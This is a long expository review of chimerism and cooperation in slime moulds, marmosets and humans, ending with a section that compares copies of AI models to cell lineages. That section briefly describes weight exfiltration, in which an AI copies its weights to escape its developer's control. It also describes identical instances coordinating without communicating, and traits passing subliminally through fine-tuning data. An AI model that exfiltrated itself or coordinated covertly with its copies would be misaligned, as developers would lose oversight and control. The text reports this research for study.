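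Medina and colleagues argue that short stalks would limit obligate cheaters in nature even where relatedness is low. An earlier experiment supports part of this argument, since fruit flies carried fewer spores from fruiting bodies that researchers had flattened. Nobody tested whether flies also carry fewer spores from stalks that are merely shorter. A shorter stalk would also reduce dispersal equally for every spore in the body, so if all fruiting bodies contained the same proportion of cheaters, the cheaters' relative advantage would not change. Short stalks can limit cheaters only if the proportion of cheaters varies among fruiting bodies, which requires some relatedness.

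### Recognition by paired proteins

*Dictyostelium* cells can also raise relatedness by sorting themselves. The genes for two of their surface proteins, TgrB1 and TgrC1, vary greatly among wild strains. TgrC1 on one cell binds TgrB1 on another if their variants match. When researchers gave a strain two different sets of the genes, it cooperated with carriers of either set. A match therefore leads to acceptance even if one cell also carries a variant unfamiliar to the other, as at the fusion locus of *Botryllus*.

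Ho and Shaulsky (2015), in *Temporal regulation of kin recognition maintains recognition-cue diversity and suppresses cheating*, used strains that differed only in these two genes. They let each strain develop separately for a set time, broke up the groups, mixed the cells in equal numbers and let them start again. They also mixed normal cells with *fbxA*⁻:

| Hours of development before mixing | Strains with different Tgr proteins | Cheating by *fbxA*⁻ |
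|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | sort apart | only against matching cells |
| 10 | sort less | weaker |
| 16 | mix evenly | none |

Recognition thus lasts only as long as cheating is possible. By 16 hours, four wild strains had also lost the ability to sort, and two other cheaters lost their advantage late in development. Ho and Shaulsky suggest that cells separate while they are becoming stalk or spore cells and can later combine safely into a larger slug. As in fungi, though, recognition cannot protect a clone from its own mutants.

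The short period of recognition also bears on Crozier's paradox, the predicted disadvantage of rare recognition alleles. Ho and Shaulsky mixed a few labelled cells with a large majority that had different Tgr proteins. The rare cells first moved to the edge of the mound, then rejoined the slug. They made as many spores as they did among matching cells, even when only about one cell in 100,000 was labelled.

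This removes the penalty for being rare, at least in the laboratory, but does not give rare alleles an advantage. Without such an advantage, a population would still lose alleles by chance. Protection from cheaters could provide it, as it did in some runs of the fungal simulation by Czaran and colleagues.

### The greenbeard test

Besides sorting cells, the genes for the two proteins may act as a greenbeard. A greenbeard is a gene that produces a signal, detects the same signal in others and directs help to its carriers. The name comes from an imaginary gene that gives people green beards and makes them help others who have one. A greenbeard can spread by helping its own copies, even if the helper and recipient are unrelated at other genes. Several genes can act as a greenbeard if they are close enough on a chromosome to be inherited together. *Dictyostelium* has another candidate, the adhesion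 gene *csaA*, but it does not vary in the wild, so cells cannot use it to tell strains apart.

Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024), in *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, tested whether the Tgr pair also directs altruism. They first used mutants in which TgrB1 stays active without a matching TgrC1. In equal mixtures with normal cells, cells of one such mutant gathered where the stalk forms. Normal cells made 24% more spores than they would have alone when mixed with one of the two mutants tested, and 33% more when mixed with the other.

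Deleting *tgrB1* had roughly the opposite effect. Fewer than 3% of the mutant's cells became spores when it developed alone, but its spore output rose more than sevenfold in an equal mixture with normal cells, whose output fell by 24%. The mutant gained only from partners with a matching TgrC1 protein, and this held for two sets of variants. A strain that lacked both *tgrB1* and *tgrC1* gained nothing.

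These results are good evidence that TgrC1 acts as the signal and TgrB1 as the detector that affects which cells end up in the stalk. The evidence for altruism is less complete, because altruism requires the helper to reproduce less, and the mutants with TgrB1 switched on did not make significantly fewer spores. Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues suggest that cells which would otherwise have stayed outside the fruiting body may have made up for the lost spores. With only four repeats per test, the experiment could also have missed a small drop in spore number.

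The deletion mutant is also not a cheater by the usual measure, since it never made more than half of the spores in an equal mixture. The team calls it an obligate partial cheater because it makes many more spores with a partner than alone and reduces the partner's output. The mutant still displays the signal but no longer responds to it, so it receives help without giving any. In nature, it would often be among its own copies and produce few spores.

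Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues report that neither kind of mutation has been found in sequenced wild strains. The experiment therefore shows that the genes can work as a greenbeard, but not that they spread this way. Wild amoebae with matching Tgr proteins in the same fruiting body usually belong to the same clone, so ordinary kin selection would also favour helping them.

### Whether cheating matters in soil

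Most mixing experiments omit slug migration, which may be common in soil. In *Migration in the social stage of Dictyostelium discoideum amoebae impacts competition*, Jack, Buttery and colleagues (2015) paired five wild strains in all ten combinations and let some slugs crawl towards a light while others fruited on the spot. The slugs that migrated crawled almost six centimetres on average and showed about half as much facultative cheating as those that stayed put. Experiments without migration may therefore overestimate cheating in soil.

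Mixed slugs travelled 5.5 centimetres, compared with the 6.2 expected from their two strains alone. This shortfall may not matter much near the surface. Jack and colleagues cite an experiment in which both mixed and clonal slugs easily reached the surface from a depth of one centimetre, but neither easily did so from five.

Strains that cheat in laboratory mixtures might not have evolved to cheat. Adapting to different soils could make strains differ in how many stalk cells they make or how they respond to one another's signals, and one would then outcompete the other when researchers mix them. However, amoebae that researchers kept for many generations without competition in mixed fruiting bodies became worse competitors, which suggests that selection in the wild maintains the ability to compete.

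That selection could be real but weak. Hall, Fox and colleagues (2013, *The Rate and Effects of Spontaneous Mutation on Fitness Traits*) studied lines of this species that had accumulated mutations. They inferred weak selection on competitive ability in the slug and suggested that slugs seldom contain several clones. By Gilbert and colleagues' formula, if 8% of fruiting bodies are mixed, a cheater that always avoids the stalk in them and has no disadvantage alone gains about 2.7% per round of fruiting. Real facultative cheaters probably gain less, because few avoid the stalk completely and migration reduces their advantage, but even a fraction of 2.7% can spread a mutation through a large population. The high relatedness within wild fruiting bodies can therefore explain why obligate cheaters are missing, but it does not rule out facultative cheaters that do no harm when alone.

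## Tissue surveys and case reports from marmosets and humans

Mammals can exchange cells in the womb, though they do not fuse on contact like sea squirts or assemble from loose cells like *Dictyostelium*. Marmosets, small South American monkeys, do this routinely. They usually bear fraternal twins, which grow from separate eggs and are therefore separate genets. Ross, French and Ortí (2007), in *Germ-line chimerism and paternal care in marmosets (Callithrix kuhlii)*, describe how the outer membranes around the two embryos start to fuse on day 19 of pregnancy and form a single sac by day 29. Blood vessels then connect the embryos while they are still at a very early stage. Blood-forming stem cells cross through these vessels, settle in the other twin and produce blood there for life.

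*Sibling chimerism among microglia in marmosets* (del Rosario, Krienen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that 12–80% of the DNA in a marmoset's blood comes from its twin. In one of the study's own animals, a triplet, 84% of the sampled blood cells came from her two siblings. By the formula for a fused colony, the average relatedness among blood cells is 0.89 if a sibling supplies 12% of them. If the sibling supplies half, the average is the same as in a sea squirt chimera made up equally of cells from two full siblings.

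Cattle twins also share blood, and a female that shares blood with a male twin, called a freemartin, is usually infertile. Niku, Pessa-Morikawa and colleagues (2007), in *Direct observation of hematopoietic progenitor chimerism in fetal freemartin cattle*, report that the twins' blood vessels join in about 92% of cases, from around day 30 of a 280-day pregnancy. In one female fetus with two brothers, they found a Y chromosome in 22% of the cells that carried a marker of early blood-forming cells. The true share was probably higher, because in thin slices of tissue the method detects the Y chromosome in only 40–70% of a normal bull's cells. The male cells often lay in clusters, which suggests that they had settled in the liver and multiplied there.

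### The dispute over other tissues

Ross and colleagues found chimeric samples of every marmoset tissue they tested, although biologists had long thought that marmoset chimerism was limited to blood and the organs that make or store it. They used microsatellites from 36 sets of twins in a captive colony, and classed a sample as chimeric if it contained three or four alleles at one site and the extra alleles matched the twin's. The chimeric samples included 14 of 28 spleens, 7 of 30 hearts, 2 of 36 skin samples, 1 of 31 brains, 4 of 7 sperm samples and 2 of 21 gonads.

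Any organ contains blood, so a twin's DNA in a heart does not prove that the twin's cells became heart muscle. Ross and colleagues replied that if blood were the source, organs rich in blood, such as the heart and lungs, should have been chimeric as often as blood, and that 12 animals were chimeric in other tissues but not in blood-related ones. The second argument depends on a test that seems to have missed many chimeras. It detected sibling DNA in only 22 of 45 blood samples from living animals, although earlier studies of a related species had estimated that 95% of pregnancies produce twins with chimeric blood.

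Sweeney, Curran and colleagues (2012), in *Quantitative molecular assessment of chimerism across tissues in marmosets and tamarins*, measured how much of a twin's DNA each organ contained. They looked for a Y-chromosome gene in 18 females with twin brothers, half of them marmosets and half tamarins, which are close relatives. Levels were high in bone marrow and spleen and much lower in the other organs. If stem cells had crossed between twins before the layers of the embryo formed, organs that develop from the same layer should have had similar levels, but they did not. Some marmosets had an intestinal disease in which white blood cells invade the gut, and their intestines contained more of the twin's DNA than those of healthy animals. When the team grew connective-tissue cells from skin samples, a process that removes blood cells, the twin's DNA was no longer detectable.

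Del Rosario and colleagues could tell whether each cell came from the animal itself or from a sibling by sequencing the RNA in isolated cell nuclei. This RNA shows which genes are active, and therefore what type of cell it is, and carries genetic variants that distinguish one sibling from another. Among 2.2 million nuclei from the brains of 11 marmosets, the team found sibling cells only among microglia, the brain's resident immune cells, and macrophages, which engulf debris and microbes. Siblings supplied 20–52% of the microglia and 18–64% of the macrophages, but no neurons and none of the cells that line blood vessels. In the one animal whose liver and kidney the team examined, the only clearly foreign cells were also immune cells.

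These results also explain why Ross and colleagues found so few chimeric brains. In the triplet, microglia and macrophages made up about 3.6% of brain nuclei, and about half of the microglia came from her siblings. Fewer than 2% of her brain cells were therefore foreign, a fraction that a microsatellite test could easily miss.

The proportion of microglia derived from siblings varied within a single brain. In one male, it was 11% in the thalamus and 56% in the striatum, but no region had a consistently high or low proportion across animals. Chiou and Snyder-Mackler (2024), in *Marmosets contain multitudes*, discuss two explanations. Either chance determined whose cells arrived first and multiplied, or genetic differences between the siblings made their cells respond differently to local signals. Researchers settled this question in *Botryllus* by repeating pairings, but they cannot repeat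 a marmoset pregnancy with the same twins.

### What is left of the germline claim

Blood in the samples explains most of the 2007 tissue results, but not all of the evidence about sperm and offspring. Ross and colleagues let sperm swim away from the rest of the semen before testing them, which should have left most blood cells behind. They also reported that animals in five of 15 families passed on their twins' alleles. Sweeney and colleagues wrote that their results could not explain either finding, and del Rosario and colleagues did not examine sperm or gonads.

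The apparent inheritance could come from misidentifying a parent's own genotype. Ross and colleagues took the genotype found in most of an animal's tissues to be its own and the rarer one to be its twin's. If most samples contain a lot of blood, and most of the blood comes from the twin, this rule assigns each genotype to the wrong twin. The animal would then seem to pass on its twin's alleles when it had passed on its own.

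Ross and colleagues describe one family in detail. At one site, where alleles are named by their length, the father's own alleles were 216 and 218, and his brother's were 198 and 240. One of the father's offspring had inherited 216 from him and the other 198. Confusing the brothers cannot explain this, because neither brother's genotype contains both alleles. Either the father produced sperm from both his own cells and his brother's, or the team misread a marker or was wrong about paternity. Wrong paternity is less likely because the team chose families housed with only one breeding male.

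In another case, which is harder to believe, a female with a twin brother seemed to pass on his alleles. This would require a male germ cell to develop into a working egg, which Ross and colleagues acknowledge nobody had documented in a primate. A confused genotype seems a more likely explanation.

Opinion has moved against the claim of germline chimerism, although no one has tested it directly. According to Womack's *One child, two fathers*, Kurt Benirschke, who had studied marmoset chimerism since the 1960s, doubted the claim at the time because it relied on a few markers. Soni, Versoza and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effects of chimerism on the inference of selection*, conclude that the published evidence does not support it, while Voyt (2026), in *Of Monsters and Monkeys*, still treats it as possible. The result has not been replicated and is probably wrong. Sequencing single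 sperm could settle the matter, because marmoset siblings differ at about 2.9 million sites on average. Germline chimerism would amount to the germ-cell parasitism demonstrated in sea squirts only if one twin's cells regularly displaced the other's.

### Chimeric infants and their fathers

Marmoset fathers and other group members carry the infants for much of the day. Haig (1999), in *What is a marmoset?*, suggested that chimerism could help explain this shared care. Ross and colleagues tested a version of the idea by comparing 10 infants that had sibling DNA in their hair or saliva with 20 that did not. In the first two weeks of life, fathers carried the chimeric infants more and mothers carried them less. Ross and colleagues suggest that fathers may recognise more of their own traits in a chimeric infant, or that mothers may avoid such infants and leave fathers to carry them.

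The result is a correlation in 30 infants from one colony. Saliva contains white blood cells, so a positive test may be weak evidence of chimerism in the skin or scent glands by which a father might recognise his young. Infection could also raise the number of white cells in an infant's saliva and change how its parents treat it. Womack quotes Haig as finding the pattern interesting but wanting to see it in a larger sample.

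Ross and colleagues also estimated that chimerism raises the average relatedness of male twins from 0.5 to 0.574. This matters for Hamilton's rule only if the twins' sperm are mixed. If just their blood is mixed, each twin's offspring inherit only that twin's genes, so helping to raise them brings the other twin no extra genetic benefit.

### Cells that cross between mother and fetus

Human pregnancy also mixes cells, but on a far smaller scale. Kruchen, Fehse and Müller (2024) report in *Clinical relevance of feto-maternal microchimerism in (hematopoietic stem cell) transplantation* that fetal cells appear in the mother's blood as early as the sixth week of pregnancy, and maternal cells appear in the fetus from the second trimester. Microchimerism is the presence of foreign cells that make up less than 1% of a body. The proportion is usually much lower, often about one in a million, according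 to Chua, Quilang and colleagues (2025) in *Identifying Key Questions and Challenges in Microchimerism Biology*. At that level, foreign cells from a close relative reduce the average relatedness of the body's cells by only about a millionth.

In most studies, researchers look for Y chromosomes in women. They either stain the chromosome and view it under a microscope or use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen piece of DNA until there is enough to measure. Both methods miss cells from daughters and from the woman's own mother, which have no Y chromosome. Sample size also matters. If one cell in a million is foreign, a sample of a million cells will contain none about 37% of the time. Kruchen and colleagues cite one study that found maternal cells in 11% of umbilical cord blood samples and a later one that found them in 53%. They attribute such differences partly to more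 sensitive methods.

Male DNA is common in women. *Male Microchimerism in the Human Female Brain* (Chan, Gurnot and colleagues, 2012) reports it in brain tissue taken after death from 37 of 59 women (63%). *HY Immune Tolerance Is Common in Women without Male Offspring* reports it in the white blood cells of 24 of 45 women. It was present in 16 of 26 women who had sons, in one case 35 years after the birth.

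But eight of the 19 women without sons had it too, and with groups this small the difference between 62% and 42% could easily be chance. Two of the eight had lost or ended an early pregnancy that may have been male. Three had given birth only to daughters but had older brothers, whose cells could have stayed in their mother and passed to the women before birth. So a Y chromosome in a woman's tissue shows that some of her cells came from a male, but not that he was her son.

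The number of foreign cells does not seem to grow with each birth. In mice, cells from a later pregnancy displace those from an earlier one, and a daughter's first pregnancy displaces the cells she received from her mother. Kruchen and colleagues cite a small human study in which maternal cells similarly declined with more pregnancies, while the total number of foreign cells stayed about the same.

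### What fetal cells might do for the child

Haig (2014), in *Does microchimerism mediate kin conflicts?*, reasons that because fetal cells carry the child's genes, any function they have evolved should favour those genes, even though the cells live in the mother. A child needs a healthy mother, so its cells should usually help her or at least do no harm. The interests of mother and child diverge when the mother has to divide milk, time and care among several children.

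Hamilton's rule shows when they diverge. Suppose that a fetal cell causes the mother to give her present child an extra benefit *b*, at a cost *c* to her later children. If the relatedness between the siblings is *r*, a gene acting in the fetal cell spreads when

*b* > *rc*

A mother is equally related to all her children, so a gene acting in her own cells favours the same transfer only when *b* > *c*. With full siblings, mother and child conflict when the cost is between one and two times the benefit. With half-siblings who share only a mother, the upper limit rises to four times the benefit.

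Haig suggests that fetal cells could exploit this range by increasing the mother's milk supply or delaying her next pregnancy. They could stimulate the growth of milk-producing tissue, and a few cells might be enough if they release growth factors. They could also disrupt ovulation or prevent a later embryo from implanting. In a companion paper, *Interbirth intervals* (2014), Haig states that natural selection will have favoured fetal cells that lengthen the gap between births, because longer gaps improve a child's chance of survival. Maternal cells in the child might instead benefit the mother by making the child less demanding.

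The argument is weakest on whether fetal cells have any special behaviour in the mother, a problem Haig raises himself. If they behave as they do in the child, selection will mostly reflect their effects in the child's body, where such cells are vastly more common. Microchimerism occurs in many mammals, so special functions have had time to evolve, but that does not show that any did.

Boddy, Fortunato and colleagues (2015), in *Fetal microchimerism and maternal health*, compare the views that fetal cells damage the mother's tissues, repair them, or are bystanders. Their framework allows for both help and harm. It predicts benefits where the child loses little by helping, as in healing a wound. It also predicts that fetal cells should be most common, and may be linked to worse health, in tissues that affect how much the child receives, such as the breast, the brain and the thyroid, whose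 hormones help regulate body heat. The mother's immune system should evolve to limit fetal cells.

*Microchimerism as a source of information on future pregnancies* presents a model in which a mother does not always gain by removing fetal cells. In the model, a fetus can use these cells to detect how closely related it is likely to be to her future children. If she has fewer partners than average, her children are more likely to be full siblings, and a fetus that detects this takes less from her, so selection favours mothers that keep the cells. If she has more partners than average, selection favours mothers that destroy them. The model assumes that the cells can carry this information and is not evidence that they do.

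### Wounds, autoimmune disease and cancer

Boddy and colleagues cite mouse experiments in which fetal cells moved to the mother's injured skin, heart, liver and kidneys. In women, researchers found fetal cells in healed caesarean scars, and some of these cells were making collagen, a main component of scar tissue. This is good evidence that fetal cells can take part in healing, but it does not show that they speed it up, because the mother's own cells do the same work in far greater numbers. To measure a benefit, researchers would have to compare wounds in otherwise similar mothers with and without fetal cells.

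Fetal cells could plausibly cause harm in autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissue. *Pregnancy as an important factor in female autoimmunity* describes the idea that fetal immune cells could attack the mother's tissues, as a donor's cells sometimes do after a bone marrow transplant. Boddy and colleagues list three studies that found fetal cells or male DNA more often in patients with systemic sclerosis, which hardens the skin, and two that found no difference. For lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, they list three blood studies each, of which two found such cells or DNA more often in patients and one found no difference.

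Even a consistent link would not identify the cause. The marmosets with intestinal disease had more of their twin's cells in the gut because inflammation had drawn in white blood cells from the circulation. An inflamed thyroid or joint could attract fetal cells in the same way, and those cells might then worsen the damage, repair it or have no effect.

Cancer studies show how far the correlations conflict. This selection comes from Parmeggiani, Sallinger and colleagues (2025), in *The duality of microchimerism and cancer in parous women*:

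| Cancer and sample | Women with cancer: male DNA or cells found | Comparison group: male DNA or cells found |
|---|---|---|
| Breast, blood | 14% of 35 | 43% of 47 |
| Breast, breast tissue | 26% of 19 | 63% of 19 |
| Breast, blood taken before the cancer developed | 40% of 89 | 70% of 272 |
| Colon, blood taken before the cancer developed | 90% of 67 | 70% of the same 272 |
| Thyroid, blood | 49% of 57 | 78% of 49 |
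| Skin (melanoma), tissue | 63% of 16 | 12% of 8 benign moles |

The blood samples taken before diagnosis are the most useful, because a tumour that did not yet exist could not have changed the number of foreign cells. In the study that used them, women with male DNA in their blood had a lower risk of breast cancer but a higher risk of colon cancer, even though both groups of patients were compared with the same healthy women. If fetal cells protect the breast by killing early tumours, it is unclear why they would not also protect the colon.

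Pregnancy history may explain part of the breast cancer result. Women who have been pregnant are more likely to carry male cells, and pregnancy changes the risk of several cancers through hormones and other effects. Parmeggiani and colleagues note that studies of reproduction and cancer seldom account fully for age, fertility and general health, and conclude that the role of microchimerism in cancer is still unknown. One study also found that breast cancer patients with male DNA were more likely to survive for ten years (95.8% against 88.6%), but its estimate of the effect was compatible with anything from a 94% lower risk of death to a 78% higher one.

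These studies hardly test the conflict hypothesis, because it can explain a link between fetal cells and either better or worse health. Boddy and colleagues expected that fetal cells in the breast might be linked to worse health, but most of the breast cancer studies found the opposite. Haig can explain that result too, since fetal cells that make breast tissue mature would leave fewer stem cells to turn cancerous. Finding fetal cells in the breast and brain is also weak support, because they are also found in the liver, kidneys, spleen and heart.

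Surveys can show which tissues contain foreign cells and roughly how many, but not what the cells do. They are even less suited to measuring the effect on fitness, which depends on how many children survive and reproduce. Haig's hypothesis would be easier to test by comparing milk supply or the time to the next pregnancy among women with similar numbers of births. Even then, a link between fetal cells and either outcome could arise because something else about the pregnancy affects both. Experiments that add or remove fetal cells in mice would give stronger evidence. Chua and colleagues, who include Haig and Boddy, list among the field's open questions whether microchimerism has a biological function or is just a by-product of pregnancy.

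### Human twins and people with two genomes

Some people carry far more foreign cells than microchimerism involves. The first known human chimera, a woman researchers called Mrs McK, had two blood groups because she had acquired blood-forming cells from her twin. Voyt cites an estimate that at least 8% of human fraternal twins and 21% of triplets are chimeras of this kind. Chimerism is much more common in the rare fraternal twins who share a placenta. *Monochorionic Diamniotic Twins with Sex Discordance* cites a review of 31 such cases that found chimerism in 90.3%, usually only in the blood. Doctors usually notice these twins because they differ in sex or blood group, so the 31 cases may not be typical.

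Misinterpreting chimeric blood can harm a patient more than the chimerism itself. *Identification of Germline Chimerism in Monochorionic Dizygotic Twins* describes a 2003 case in which doctors found male chromosomes in a girl's blood, suspected a disorder of the gonads, and removed her ovaries. The male cells had come from her twin. As its title indicates, the report also claims to have found germline chimerism in human twins. One such case would show that this can happen in humans, but not how often, and would not strengthen the evidence from marmosets.

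Other people have two genomes throughout the body because two embryos fused early in development. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A prenatal case misunderstood as specimen confusion*, describe a fetus whose mother had a routine test because of her age. Doctors took two consecutive samples of the fluid around the fetus through the same needle puncture. Both contained male cells, but their genotypes were completely different, as if the laboratory had mixed up two patients. Comparison with the parents' DNA showed that two eggs and two sperm had contributed to the fetus. The fluid contains cells shed from various surfaces, so these samples alone cannot show how the two cell lines were distributed among the organs.

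Comparison with the parents is essential because two cell lines do not always mean two embryos. *Appraisal of a Hypothesis on Embryo Fusion and Individuation* counts 50 human cases between 1962 and 2020 that researchers attributed to fusion, and checks each for proof of two different genetic contributions from both the mother and the father. If the mother's contribution is identical in both cell lines, a single egg fertilized by two sperm could explain the case. A mutation that affects a whole chromosome can also give a mosaic two visibly different cell lines.

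If both cell lines reach the ovaries or testes, a parent can pass on a genome that a cheek swab or blood test misses. *A case of chimerism-induced paternity confusion* traces one disputed family relationship to such a parent. Such cases are the closest human parallel to germ-cell parasitism, but they give no evidence that one cell line has an inherited ability to take over the other's reproduction.

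Chen and colleagues put the number of reported human chimeras of this type at fewer than 100. Most are discovered through an unexpected result, such as a mismatched blood group, unusual sexual development or a failed parentage test. People whose two cell lines have the same sex and blood group rarely have a reason to be tested, so the number of reports is only a minimum.

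## Copies of one AI model: arguments and measurements

Copies of an AI model start out more alike than the cells of any body. A language model such as GPT-4o or Claude consists of billions of numbers called weights, which developers set by training the model on text. A computer can copy these weights exactly, so a company can run thousands of identical copies. These copies can still come to behave differently, and developers can change the weights of only some of them. As with cells, researchers can then ask whether later copies inherit a difference, whether it gives copies rival interests, and whether copies can detect it.

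### What counts as one AI

Writers on AI safety have compared the question of what counts as one AI to the question of what counts as one individual in Pando, the aspen clone. "An AI" could mean a set of weights, one running conversation, or the character that those weights produce across many conversations. These writers infer that instances with the same weights might coordinate without communicating, because each can predict the others from its own response to the same situation.

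Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, look for a way to count AIs that courts could use. They imagine a home assistant that starts 17 copies of itself to speed up an internet connection. One of these agents, or a model from one of several other companies, then connects to a defence contractor's network without permission. The assistant and its copies might be one agent, because they began identical, or 18 agents, each with its own task and memory.

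They argue that the law should count agents by their goals, and illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose Anna is always blamed for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If each twin is happy as long as either succeeds, they can shift blame and money between them, so the law has to punish both. The twins come from one fertilised egg in both cases, so we can't tell from a common origin whether their interests coincide.

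Arbel and colleagues propose a company that people own and AIs run, which can act only through a secure digital certificate. An AI manager that gave the certificate to an AI with different goals could lose the company's money and computing power, so managers would have a reason to test their subordinates, and companies that tested them badly would fail. The proposal's weakness is that the certificate shows an AI's authority but not its goals. An AI whose goals change after it receives the certificate still holds it, much as a mutant cell keeps the recognition alleles of its clone.

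In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman argued that competition could favor superorganisms among brain emulations, which are hypothetical software reproductions of a person's brain. He used "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Copies of an emulation would start with the same values but could diverge with experience. A superorganism could save an emulation at its most productive moment, make a copy for each short task, and delete the copy before its values changed. In a competitive market, lineages that accepted deletion could then outbid others for computing power. Shulman extended the argument to AI programs in a talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), whose abstract compares such groups to social insects.

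Returning copies of a model to a saved state controls divergence more strictly than a single-cell bottleneck does, because the owner has already tested the saved version. But any flaw the tests missed will be in every copy.

The argument is weaker on why emulations would accept deletion. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. As he notes, that question concerns a person's future self, not copies that exist side by side. He adds that an emulation that cared equally about two descendants would want them to care equally about each other, and could train them to do so. Animal parents have much less control over their offspring, which allows the conflicts between mother and child that Haig describes.

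An operator can end an instance of a current AI model without its consent. The copies' cohesion therefore depends on the operator's control and is not evidence that they share aims.

### How copies come to differ

Instances can diverge in three ways. The comparison of fine-tuning with mutation comes from the published work discussed here, while the other two comparisons in the table are inferences from how the systems work.

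| Source of difference | What changes | How later copies acquire it | Closest match in biology | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | the text an instance is working from | only if someone supplies the same text | cells with one genome in different roles | inference |
| Stored memory | notes kept outside the weights | an operator copies the notes | chemical marks on DNA | inference |
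| Fine-tuning | the weights | automatically, with the weights | mutation | published |

Context is everything an instance has received in the current session, such as instructions, documents and earlier messages. It can change the output greatly without changing the weights, much as a liver cell and a nerve cell differ despite sharing a genome. Some systems also save notes and load them into later sessions. These notes persist and can pass to copies while the weights stay the same, as methyl groups on a beech tree's DNA can without a change in the DNA sequence. Unlike the methyl groups, the notes can be read or deleted by an operator, or combined with those of other instances in one file.

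Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examines about two million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and treats a difference between a parent model and its fine-tuned descendant as a mutation. It follows traits such as licence, language and task. Changes between any two traits mostly go in one direction. Mutations in DNA have biases too, but developers usually fine-tune a model to get a particular result. The traits are descriptions of the models, so the survey does not measure how much the weights changed.

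*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) uses the same comparison for new models that differ slightly from a parent. At one setting, simulated populations reached an average fitness of 0.962 with mutation and 0.698 without it. Variation can therefore help selection under the simulation's rules, but this result does not show that fine-tuning usually improves a real model.

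Even a small fine-tuning run changes more positions than a typical mutation. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights in place and trains an addition to them. For one block of weights *W*₀, the result is

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

where *B* and *A* are two much smaller blocks, *α* sets the size of the change, and *r* is the rank, which here has nothing to do with relatedness. A block of 4,000 by 4,000 has 16 million weights. At rank 8, LoRA trains only 64,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many, but multiplying *B* by *A* can alter all 16 million weights slightly. The share of altered weights is therefore a poor measure of how far two copies have diverged. A developer can also remove the addition and recover the original exactly, which no body can do with a mutation.

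The biological comparison is weakest on selection. Unlike a cheater cell, an AI instance normally cannot multiply on its own, so it does not leave more copies by doing less work for more computing time. A company decides which version to run and how many instances to start. This is closer to growers choosing which orange trees to propagate than to competition between cells inside one tree.

That would change if copying depended on what instances did. In Shulman's market, productive lineages get more computing power and so become more numerous. Arbel and colleagues also discuss weight exfiltration, in which an AI copies its weights to the internet to escape its developer's control. A developer, or an AI with similar access, could then quickly spread changes acquired during work by training them into the next version, whereas a skin cell has no comparable way to pass its mutations to an egg.

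### A trait passed through lists of numbers

Fine-tuning can also pass on differences that the developer did not intend. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model acquires a trait from another through data that seem unrelated to that trait. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) outlines the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and have it continue short sequences of numbers. They fine-tune a "student" model on those numbers without showing it the instruction. The student then names owls when asked about animals and brings them up in answers to everyday questions.

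Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student having the same starting weights. Under certain conditions, training such a student on the teacher's output moves it towards the teacher in general, including in ways unrelated to numbers. In their experiments, they found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether shared weights are necessary. They worked mainly with Pythia-160M, a small model that exists in several versions. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on the teachers' numbers, and trained control students on numbers from unaltered models. They then counted the students that favoured the animal more strongly than every control did:

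| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

In the row where both differ, chance would rarely put more than about 2% of students above every control, so a common base is not necessary, though it makes the effect far stronger. But the advantage of a common base disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which carry much more information than a list of numbers. In 13 of 30 pairs of different models trained this way, the student showed more transfer than it did with a teacher of its own kind.

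The effect is also easily lost when the prompt changes. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the larger model Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. At rank 32, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as the training. The rate was 12.9% with no instruction and 19.9% with an instruction that called the model ChatGPT. The inherited change was still in the weights but had less effect in these other contexts, like a gene that is active in only some tissues.

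Nief and colleagues found that transfer disappears when researchers train all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, and concluded that it is a by-product of LoRA. Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, so this conclusion is too general. The two teams used different models and training settings, and transfer may depend on both. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models when an instruction supplied the teacher's bias, and none for a more complex bias, "AI is superior to humans".

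Subliminal learning is good evidence that a copy can inherit a difference its developer never chose. Most of the evidence concerns models' favourite animals, though, and a developer still has to train the student model. Two instances that only exchange messages do not change each other's weights.

### How alike the answers are

If copies behave as one agent, they should make the same mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this with Fermi estimation, the rough estimation of unfamiliar quantities. On the main set of questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, out of a maximum of 1. For answers from two different models, the correlation was 0.591. On three other sets, the same-model correlation ranged from 0.733 to 0.913 and was always higher than the correlation for different models.

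A standard formula converts such a correlation, *ρ*, into the number of independent opinions that *N* answers are worth:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Thirty answers from one model are equivalent to only 1.10 independent answers. By the same formula, single answers from 30 different models would be equivalent to about 1.65. Most of the repetition therefore comes from factors that different models share, such as overlapping training text and questions that mislead nearly all of them, rather than from identical weights.

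*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Models from different companies can therefore make more similar errors than people do, even though people belong to one species and often read the same news.

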